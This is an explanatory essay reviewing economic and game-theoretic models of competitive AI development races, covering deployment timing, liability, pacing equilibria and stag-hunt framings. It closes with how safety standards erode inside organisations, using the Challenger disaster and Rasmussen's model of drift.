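In most markets, the firm that comes second still gets some of the business. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that share a market and choose when to deploy. Each can release its model in the first period or spend that period testing it. Deployment shows for certain whether the model is safe. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. A firm can withdraw an unsafe model after the first period, and the model then causes no further harm.

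A firm that deploys a safe model earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. The model is unsafe with prior probability λ, in which case the firm pays a liability of L. Two firms that start together split these amounts equally. If only one firm deploys in the first period and its model is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, when the other arrives. The first-mover advantage is k minus one half.

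Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early firm might keep more than half. Users supply prompts and corrections that help improve the model, and a better internal model speeds up work on its successor. Customers also find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and fits into their work. These effects vary in strength. For example, user data gives less of an advantage if rivals can get similar data or if the model soon stops learning much from it.

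Take two firms whose models share the same flaws, so that either both are safe or neither is. Let λ be 20% and L be 4.35, let the first mover keep 60% of the market, and let both periods count equally. Testing is perfect. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.35 = −0.07 in the first period. The firms' total expected profits are then:

| | Firm B deploys now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
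| **Firm A deploys now** | A 0.365, B 0.365 | A 0.41, B 0.32 |
| **Firm A waits** | A 0.32, B 0.41 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

Each firm earns more by deploying in the first period, whatever the other does, so both deploy. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Each firm earns 0.365, but would earn 0.40 if both waited, which would also give the highest joint profit.

With perfect testing, the outcome depends on two quantities. The first is the expected loss from deploying now, which is 0.07 here. The second is the gain from getting in early:

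Gain = δ × (probability that both models are safe) × (k − ½)

The factor δ, the weight on the second period, is 1 in the example. The gain is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, more than the loss, so both firms deploy. If the models' risks were independent, the probability that both are safe would fall to 0.64 and the gain to 0.064. Because that is more than half the loss but less than the whole loss, there would be two equilibria, and both firms would wait or both would deploy, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute joint deployment in this case to fear of missing out. If the first mover also kept only 55% of the market, the gain would be 0.032, less than half the loss, and both firms would wait.

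Similar models make a race more likely, even though the similarity doesn't make either firm's model more dangerous. When the two firms' models are likely to turn out safe together, each firm expects to face a competitor in the second period, so an early start is worth more. Developers that use similar architectures and training methods may be in this position.

Imperfect testing can produce the opposite problem. Suppose again that the models share the same flaws, but λ is 28%, L is 4, and tests catch an unsafe model only three times out of four. If both firms deploy now, each expects a profit of 0.16. If both wait, each expects 0.115, because the tests may miss an unsafe model. Their joint profit is higher if at least one deploys and finds out whether the models are safe. But a firm that deploys alone expects only 0.032, while the one that watches expects 0.288, so both wait.

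Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judged against the firms' joint profit. Society may still be better off when both firms wait if an unsafe model would do great harm to outsiders. As the probability of an unsafe model rises, the outcome in the general model shifts from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then to firms waiting with or without competition. Higher risk eventually stops the race here, unlike in the "suicide region", because a firm can avoid liability by holding back but can't avoid a shared catastrophe that way.

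Liability can correct part of the problem. Let D be the total harm to society from an unsafe model and C the benefit to consumers from a safe one, measured against a profit of 1. A single firm has the same incentives as society if:

L = D/(1 + C)

With D = 20 and C = 3, the right liability is 5. Ignoring the option to test first, society gains from immediate deployment if the probability that the model is unsafe is below 16.7%, and a firm with a liability of 5 applies the same threshold. A firm liable for all 20 would deploy only below 4.8%, which is too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. A firm with a liability of 2 would deploy at probabilities up to 33%.

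This condition aligns two competing firms' interests with society's only if the firms act as one. Competition can still make them deploy too early. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between models, but doubt that governments have good tools for either. They see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act. The formula also works only if the firm can pay and the harm stops when the firm withdraws its product. If the harm is irreversible, learning from early deployment has no value in the model, because the firm finds out too late.

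### How unsafe development spreads

A company may also copy whatever works for others without calculating an equilibrium. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate more successful ones. Two players race over several rounds. In each round, a safe player pays for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe player skips them and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the players share if they tie. A winner that skipped precautions loses everything with probability p.

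If the prize is large compared with the income from each round, the smaller costs and benefits hardly matter. Counting what a player earns per round in a race between two safe players as 1, the payoffs are:

| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe player** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe player** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p), that is, if p > 1 − 1/s. But safe development spreads through a large population only if its payoffs against a safe and an unsafe opponent add up to more than those of unsafe development. This requires 1 > 3s(1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(3s).

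For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safety prevails because cutting corners is too dangerous. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the dilemma zone, safe development is better for the players as a group, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Below 0.33, the speed is worth the risk even for the group.

At p = 0.5, an unsafe player earns 1.5 against a safe one and 0.75 against another unsafe one. A safe player earns 1 against a safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. Each player therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. At p = 0.7, an unsafe player earns only 0.9 against a safe one, so neither of two safe players gains by switching. Unsafe development still spreads more easily through the population, because a safe player still earns nothing against an unsafe one. A group of safe developers near the top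 of the dilemma zone might therefore stay safe if they all started that way and no unsafe developer joined them.

The lower threshold doesn't count harm to others, because a disaster hurts only the player who took the risk. If the public also suffered, safe development would be better for society at lower values of p, and the dilemma zone would be wider. Han and colleagues find this large conflict between individual and common interest when the race is short and the prize greatly exceeds the income earned along the way. They also test rewards and penalties as ways to resolve it. Simple reciprocity, in which a player starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, does not help in their model.

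People seem to respond to their rivals more than this model allows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Han co-wrote, used the same speed gain of 1.5 and has data on 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, an unsafe choice paid more and moved the player faster. Every race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

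A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The probability rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

If the thresholds from the earlier model carried over, the 60% group would be in the dilemma zone and the 90% group would play safe. In a preregistered comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose unsafe development (t = −0.01). The players' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

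The researchers found clearer patterns in exploratory analysis, which they chose after these null results. In the two fullest regressions, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by 83% to 90% (coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64). This would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, after a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in a similar regression that left out the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the coefficients suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.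 Race winners also chose unsafe development more often on average than losers.

Every group played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how much safer the players would have been without a rival. Competition's effect on safety has to be inferred from how players reacted to a rival. The setbacks also affected only the players themselves, whereas a real developer's mistakes could harm outsiders.

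### How strong the prize would have to be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute to spend on capability research. In the main scenario, each chooses 50%, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

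These results follow from a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Catastrophe is more likely in the race than under the common rule because the developers compete for a commercial prize and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap in probability disappears. That figure depends on the order of removal, because each force strengthens the other. On average across both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one.

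The contest's large role comes partly from the way Gan sets up the calculation. At the assumed speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and neglect of the danger to others could make a developer forgo a reduction of at most 0.0075, and Gan sets the strength of the contest high enough to explain the rest. The result shows how much the prize would have to matter for developers to race this fast under these conditions, but nobody has measured whether it matters that much. If the whole period took less than about 13 months, or the catastrophe probability at full speed were below about 11.8%, no strength of contest would make the assumed speed an equilibrium.

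The model's results are also a reason to be careful with the safety share as a measure. If all the developers raise the share of compute they devote to safety research from the initial 5% to 25% but keep racing, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so five times the compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Slower development does more because it gives safety research extra months before each new level of capability arrives.

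One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. If the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same, adding developers makes each one race harder. If every extra developer brings its own danger, each may devote less of its compute to research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to leave the speed of the race unchanged. The accord sets no limit on research, so a developer gains as much from going faster as before.

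In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Openness has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it lets teams see how far ahead a rival is but doesn't let them catch up, which makes a close race more dangerous. Real open releases fall between these two cases, because developers publish late and withhold some findings.

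All these models simplify how developers respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and tied firms may both pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe.

### Doubts about the prize and the trade-off

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Supporters treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the paper is right, a participant that considers only its own interests could still be better off holding back.

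The AI market of 2026 seems to have room for more than one winner. Anthropic kept growing quickly in the third quarter even though, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new model impressed customers more. But race models that include a prize for the winner are about something larger, such as control over the first AGI, and its value can't be estimated from sales figures.

Developers' beliefs about the prize may be enough to start a race, even if the prize turns out to be small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests treating company leaders as rational people who believe that winning means deciding the fate of humanity. Such a leader might accept risks that no ordinary market advantage would justify. A regulator that reduced first-mover advantages in sales would then have little effect on the race.

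The same paper questions the assumption of a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Because some safety work also improves the product, fierce competition should encourage precautions against many kinds of accident. The paper argues that companies still neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition could therefore raise the share of resources a company spends on safety overall while lowering the share spent on preventing the worst outcomes. The race models describe spending on preventing the worst outcomes much better than they describe safety spending as a whole.

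Even safety research that doesn't improve the product doesn't have to slow a developer down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that extra compute for safety can come from customers instead of capability research. New capabilities then arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service. In one scenario, a rule that takes compute from customers and spends it on safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

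Under this option, a developer loses revenue instead of speed. If only one developer diverted machines from paying users, it would have less money for its next model, and its rivals could take the customers it turned away.

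## When racing continues and when restraint can last

In the one-shot race models, each developer chooses its speed or level of safety only once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper of September 2026 that opens with Amodei's call for pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. This depends mainly on how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety work advances. Under some conditions, lasting restraint and an endless race are both possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

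### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm moves above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain too capable until the threshold catches up.

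Each firm's profit at any moment is:

Profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

The hazard rate may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. The paper summarises this rate in one number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard rate. If the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold, λ equals that rate.

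The main theorem compares λ with two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing forever is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

Each cutoff is a firm's net loss from one of two kinds of restraint, before counting the hazard avoided. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses growth of (1 − g)α from its own capability but escapes damage of (1 − g)β from its rival's. The difference is the lower cutoff. If the hazard they avoid is smaller than that, even joint restraint leaves them worse off than racing. Neither firm will then accept pacing, because each can guarantee itself at least the value of a race by racing, whatever its rival does.

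A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Between the cutoffs, restraint is therefore worthwhile when both firms slow down but not when only one does. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

This example uses α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.6, and treats one unit of the model's time as ten years. A firm at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profit and takes 10% a year from its rival's, and the hazard above the threshold is 6% a year. With a discount rate of 30% a year, joint racing is worth 3.85 years of current profit to each firm.

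| Safety speed g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of joint pacing, in years of current profit | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.70 | Racing; pacing fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 | Both are possible |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.44 | Pacing; racing fails |

At g = 0.5, two firms that slow down together each give up 5% a year to avoid a 6% hazard, while a leader that slows down alone gives up 10% a year to avoid the same hazard.

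The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. Firms that also respond to past behaviour have more options, and some of these are less safe than pacing. If the firms are patient enough and the hazard is low enough, they can cooperate by taking turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by staying at the threshold.

### If safety progress depended on the firms

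The paper holds g fixed, so the three rows of the table describe three separate worlds. Comparing them doesn't solve a model in which the firms' choices change g, but it does suggest how joint drift could arise if g depended on safety investment.

Suppose that two firms start at g = 0.5, where both outcomes are possible, and come to expect a race. Each moves compute and staff from safety to capability, and safety research slows until g falls to 0.3. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium, so only racing can last, partly because the firms expected it. If the firms expect pacing instead, they need less compute for capability and can spend more on safety. If that raises g to 0.75, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. In both cases, a change in the incentive to go faster changes safety investment, which reinforces the original change.

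Several things could weaken this loop. Each firm might leave safety research to the other, since a higher threshold protects both. Universities and governments also contribute to g, and their work doesn't stop when the firms cut theirs. More capable models might speed up safety research too, so racing could raise g as well as lower it. A full model would need to weigh these effects against each other and include firms that foresee how their current spending changes the game later.

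Whether safety progress can rule out permanent racing also depends on the shape of the hazard. With a constant hazard above the threshold, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress always rules it out. If the hazard instead starts at zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the firms' distance above it, small overshoots are almost harmless, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. With the same α, β and discount rate, this happens whenever the hazard rate rises by 4 or less for each unit of capability above the threshold. More safety research would then make pacing easier but would not rule out racing.

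### Expectations and the difficulty of turning back

When both outcomes are possible, each manager does best to match what they expect the rival to do, whether that is racing or pacing. The technology and the market therefore don't determine which outcome the firms will reach.

Developers talk publicly as if they are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). These answers are weak evidence because they aren't binding, and an executive who intended to race regardless could have given the same ones.

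*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example of how a well-meant slowdown can fail. A firm with a small lead sits exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it avoids danger for a while but loses its lead, and its expected payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The same slowdown would lead to permanent safety if the rival stopped racing once it caught up. The leader can't tell in the first few months which kind of rival it has, because both race while behind.

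Expectations also make a race hard to reverse. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.6, pacing is possible if g is at least 0.4, and racing is possible if g is at most 0.7. If two firms are pacing at g = 0.5 and budget cuts lower g to 0.35, pacing breaks down and they start to race. If they later restore their safety budgets and g returns to 0.5, pacing is possible again, but so is racing, and the firms may keep racing because each has recently seen its rival race. To rule out a permanent race through safety research alone, they would have to raise g above 0.7, well above the level at which they once paced.

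By then, they may also have gone too far above the threshold. Two tied firms that want to return to safety have to wait for safety progress to catch up. While waiting, they gain no new capability and still face the hazard. Under the paper's pacing strategy, they wait only if the gap is small. In the worked case, both firms prefer to keep racing after about four and a half months of joint racing at g = 0.5, or about three years and eight months at g = 0.75. Faster safety progress therefore gives firms more time to change their minds.

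A firm's trust in its rival can matter as much as the payoffs. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can never restart development once they stop. Only new development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. Each firm suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose the technology is so dangerous that either rational firm would stop at once if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium still leads to disaster with certainty, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both possible. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

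### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Firms can sustain pacing in the middle range by threatening that both will race from then on if either departs from the threshold. The threat deters a firm only if its rival would notice the departure soon enough. Timely detection is a problem among AI developers because they use new models internally before releasing them.

An extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag, L, between developing a model internally and deploying it. Rivals see a model only when it is deployed, which is also when profits and danger start. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. It keeps this lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

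Pacing fails at a hazard below the lower cutoff, however short the lag is, and survives any lag at a hazard above the upper cutoff. In between, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a maximum. The paper's formula puts this maximum at about ten and a half months in the worked case at g = 0.5. It would be about two years and nine months at g = 0.6, and less than five months at g = 0.45. If safety research slowed down, rivals would therefore have to detect cheating sooner, even if their ability to observe each other had not improved.

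A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this extension whatever the lag. The extension also treats internal models as harmless until release, which is doubtful for models that do research and write code inside the company.

The paper suggests that developers could shorten the lag by hosting an embedded evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR that follows research inside the company. This works only if the evaluator's findings reach the rival. An evaluator that reports in confidence to the company's board may catch dangerous behaviour, but the rival learns nothing and has no added reason to hold back.

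*Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The first firm to stop therefore falls behind while the other continues, and the danger continues too. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If detection is fast, racing eventually stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to be the second to stop.

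Because of this preference, a modest improvement in transparency can discourage restraint. With intermediate trust, faster detection means that firms lose less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Both firms may then wait for each other, although they would have stopped at once when detection was slower. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection becomes even faster. The other model has no such effect, because its firms can resume development at any time and punish a rival that takes advantage of them.

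Even instant detection doesn't guarantee that firms stop early. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, two firms share a market whose value to each grows by 30% with every unit of its own technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 40% per unit. If a lead brought no extra market share, the firms would stop after 1.0 units, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If market share depends on the lead, the firms still coordinate on stopping, but they do so later. At the sensitivity used for some of the paper's charts, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%.

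### Deploying at an expected loss

Restraint has much poorer prospects in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the real-options model with the "suicide region". Its author, the finance researcher David Tan, looks at the moment when either of two participants could deploy AGI. He has countries such as the United States and China in mind as well as companies. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each participant, I the cost of deploying and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

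Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a participant asks whether it would rather lead or follow, this term cancels out. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above a different level, the survival threshold:

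V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The suicide region lies between the preemption threshold and the survival threshold. When I = 10, π = 80%, D = 100 and the follower gets none of AGI's value, these thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. Doubling D to 200 widens the region, because the survival threshold rises to 62.5 while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5.

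Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster too small to end the race by itself, will not deter the participants. It may convince them that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold unless each participant considers itself the more careful one. In that case, a larger D lowers the threshold, so a warning shot may even speed up the race. Suppose each participant puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. With D = 100, the fear of leaving AGI to the rival lowers the threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. With D = 200, the threshold falls to zero, and each would deploy AGI merely to keep the other from doing so. This could describe developers who say they entered the race to make it safer.

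The claim about warning shots is too strong even within the model. Participants may learn from an accident that their methods are less reliable than they thought, which would lower π. If π fell from 80% to 50%, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, because the prize would be less likely. Tan also allows that a disaster could matter if it led to new liability rules or an agreement to share the prize. And some incidents hurt the company responsible more than its rivals. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face hack is hard to explain in a model where everyone suffers equally.

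The model's conclusion depends mostly on excluding the case where neither participant deploys. When AGI is worth 20, leading brings −14 and following brings −20, but each participant gets 0 if neither deploys. Tan excludes this case because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the participant does not. Waiting achieves nothing if he is right, but both participants do better by waiting if the rival would also wait.

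The two-speed model gives the opposite result on warning shots for the same reason. At g = 0.5, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.6 would take them past the lower cutoff and make pacing possible. An estimate above 1.0 would rule out permanent racing. Danger restrains firms in that model because a slowdown by the leader lowers the risk and the rival can respond to the slowdown. The models' results differ because the models differ on whether one developer's restraint changes anything. It probably changes more in a race between two or three leaders than in one where many others could deploy the same technology within weeks.

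Tan derives two remedies. The first is a liability of 2D that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe model, secured by a deposit. The second is to give the follower a large enough share of the prize, 40% in the example with D = 100. Either would raise the preemption threshold to 62.5, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two participants combined. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the liability rule is more practical for smaller disasters.

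His model also assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate while the participants wait. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) lets funding for alignment research raise that rate. An intermediary arranges deals in which developers share compute and data, charges a fee for each deal and spends the proceeds on the research. If the follower gets 20% of the prize and D is again 100, the suicide region disappears once the chance of safe deployment reaches 96.7%. Reaching that level takes 6.8 years if researchers reduce the remaining chance of failure at a rate of 50% a year, and 4.6 years if the fees raise that rate by ten percentage points every year.

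The result holds only if the region closes before AGI becomes valuable enough for someone to deploy it, and the region never closes completely if the follower gets nothing. The research must also advance safety without advancing capability. Kapelko shows that if too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, every extra deal makes the race more dangerous. This model is closer to joint drift than one with fixed safety progress, but the fee sets the amount of safety funding, and the developers don't choose it in response to each other.

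### Which game the race is

Much of the public argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer a joint pause. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defends this view even for catastrophic risks. It argues that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, and that caution makes the race worse. Falling behind looks like a certain and immediate loss, while a catastrophe is only probable and in the future, so cautious participants first guard against falling behind.

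The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* objects that this holds only while the risk is low. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 1, losing to the other side's safe system is worth −1, and a joint pause is worth 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the expected payoffs if a catastrophe is worth −9.

| What the two sides do | Payoff if the chance of catastrophe is 5% | Payoff if it is 20% |
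|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| One builds while the other pauses | 0.5 for the builder | −1.0 for the builder |
| Both build | −0.45 each | −1.8 each |
| One pauses while the other builds | −1.4 for the one that pauses | −2.6 for the one that pauses |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that expects the other to pause prefers to pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a probability of 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99.

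An agreement is easier in a stag hunt because neither side wants to break it as long as it trusts the other, but the trust required can still be very high. If p is the chance of catastrophe, a side should pause only if it puts the probability that the other will pause at (1 − p)/(pk) or higher. With k = 9, this threshold is 44% when p is 20%, but 90% when p is 11%. Just above the switching point, the game is formally a stag hunt, but slight suspicion is enough to start a race.

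The post argues that leading developers take the danger seriously enough for its reasoning to apply to them, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But both sides have to see the game the same way. If one puts the risk at 5%, it will build, and the other will then build too, whatever its own estimate. A company that counted only its own profits might have a k close to 1, since the most it can lose is its own future. It would then see a stag hunt only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 50%.

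In models of rival states, too, the game changes with the stakes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Acceleration is more likely if the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to join.

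*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability between the two sides. A side that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and one that pauses accepts none. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they don't, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these cases, the game may be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last possibility weakens the hope that a laggard will follow a responsible leader's example. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower also races towards a waiting leader, but under the pacing strategy it stops once it has caught up at the threshold.

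Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more likely because experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. The evidence for this comes largely from open letters and opinion polls, whereas the model depends on how governments value a catastrophe. Public fear may eventually change how governments value it, but polls don't show that this has happened.

Unsafe development can be the better choice in each round of a race and still leave everyone worse off over the whole race. In a single round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who both choose unsafe development earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each. That round poses no dilemma, because unsafe development is better individually and jointly. But the risk of a setback builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59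 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. With a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe players still do better, with 61 points each. At 60%, they get only 27. A manager who judges each release by itself could therefore see no conflict between speed and profit, even when the releases together make every company worse off.

Whether firms race also depends on whether they can respond to each other. Take the two firms at g = 0.5 again, and suppose that each must commit forever to racing or pacing. Each gets 4.0 years of current profit if both pace and 3.85 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4.76 and its rival gets 2.78. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms race. But if the rival can see the first firm speed up and follow immediately, the first firm gets only 3.85, less than the 4.0 it had when both were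 pacing.

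## How safety standards loosen inside a company

The race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker that picks a level of safety. In a real company, many people set that level through small choices about which tests to skip, which warnings to follow up and which rules to rewrite. Standards can fall this way without anyone deciding to lower them. Researchers have described this happening in spaceflight and heavy industry, and AI developers have published enough since 2023 for a first look at whether it is happening at their companies.

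### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) why the shuttle kept flying.

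Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeated the same steps. When a flight produced a sign of danger, engineers formally acknowledged it, studied the damage, and found reasons to think the joint still had a margin of safety. Managers then officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return became evidence for accepting the risk the next time. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. She called this the normalization of deviance.

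Challenger was lost on the space shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%.

Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules before the Challenger launch, and that years of production pressure had shaped what they regarded as normal. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. On the eve of the launch, engineers worried about the cold could not supply the numbers expected at NASA, and they lost the argument. This loosening of standards is easier to stop if staff must judge every anomaly against the original limit, if someone who did not approve the earlier exceptions can refuse the next one, and if those who want to launch have to prove that it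 is safe.

### Migration towards the boundary

Standards can also slip when there is no anomaly to explain away. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, staff have more work than they will accept, or accidents happen. As Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains, managers push for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People notice costs and tiredness every week, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

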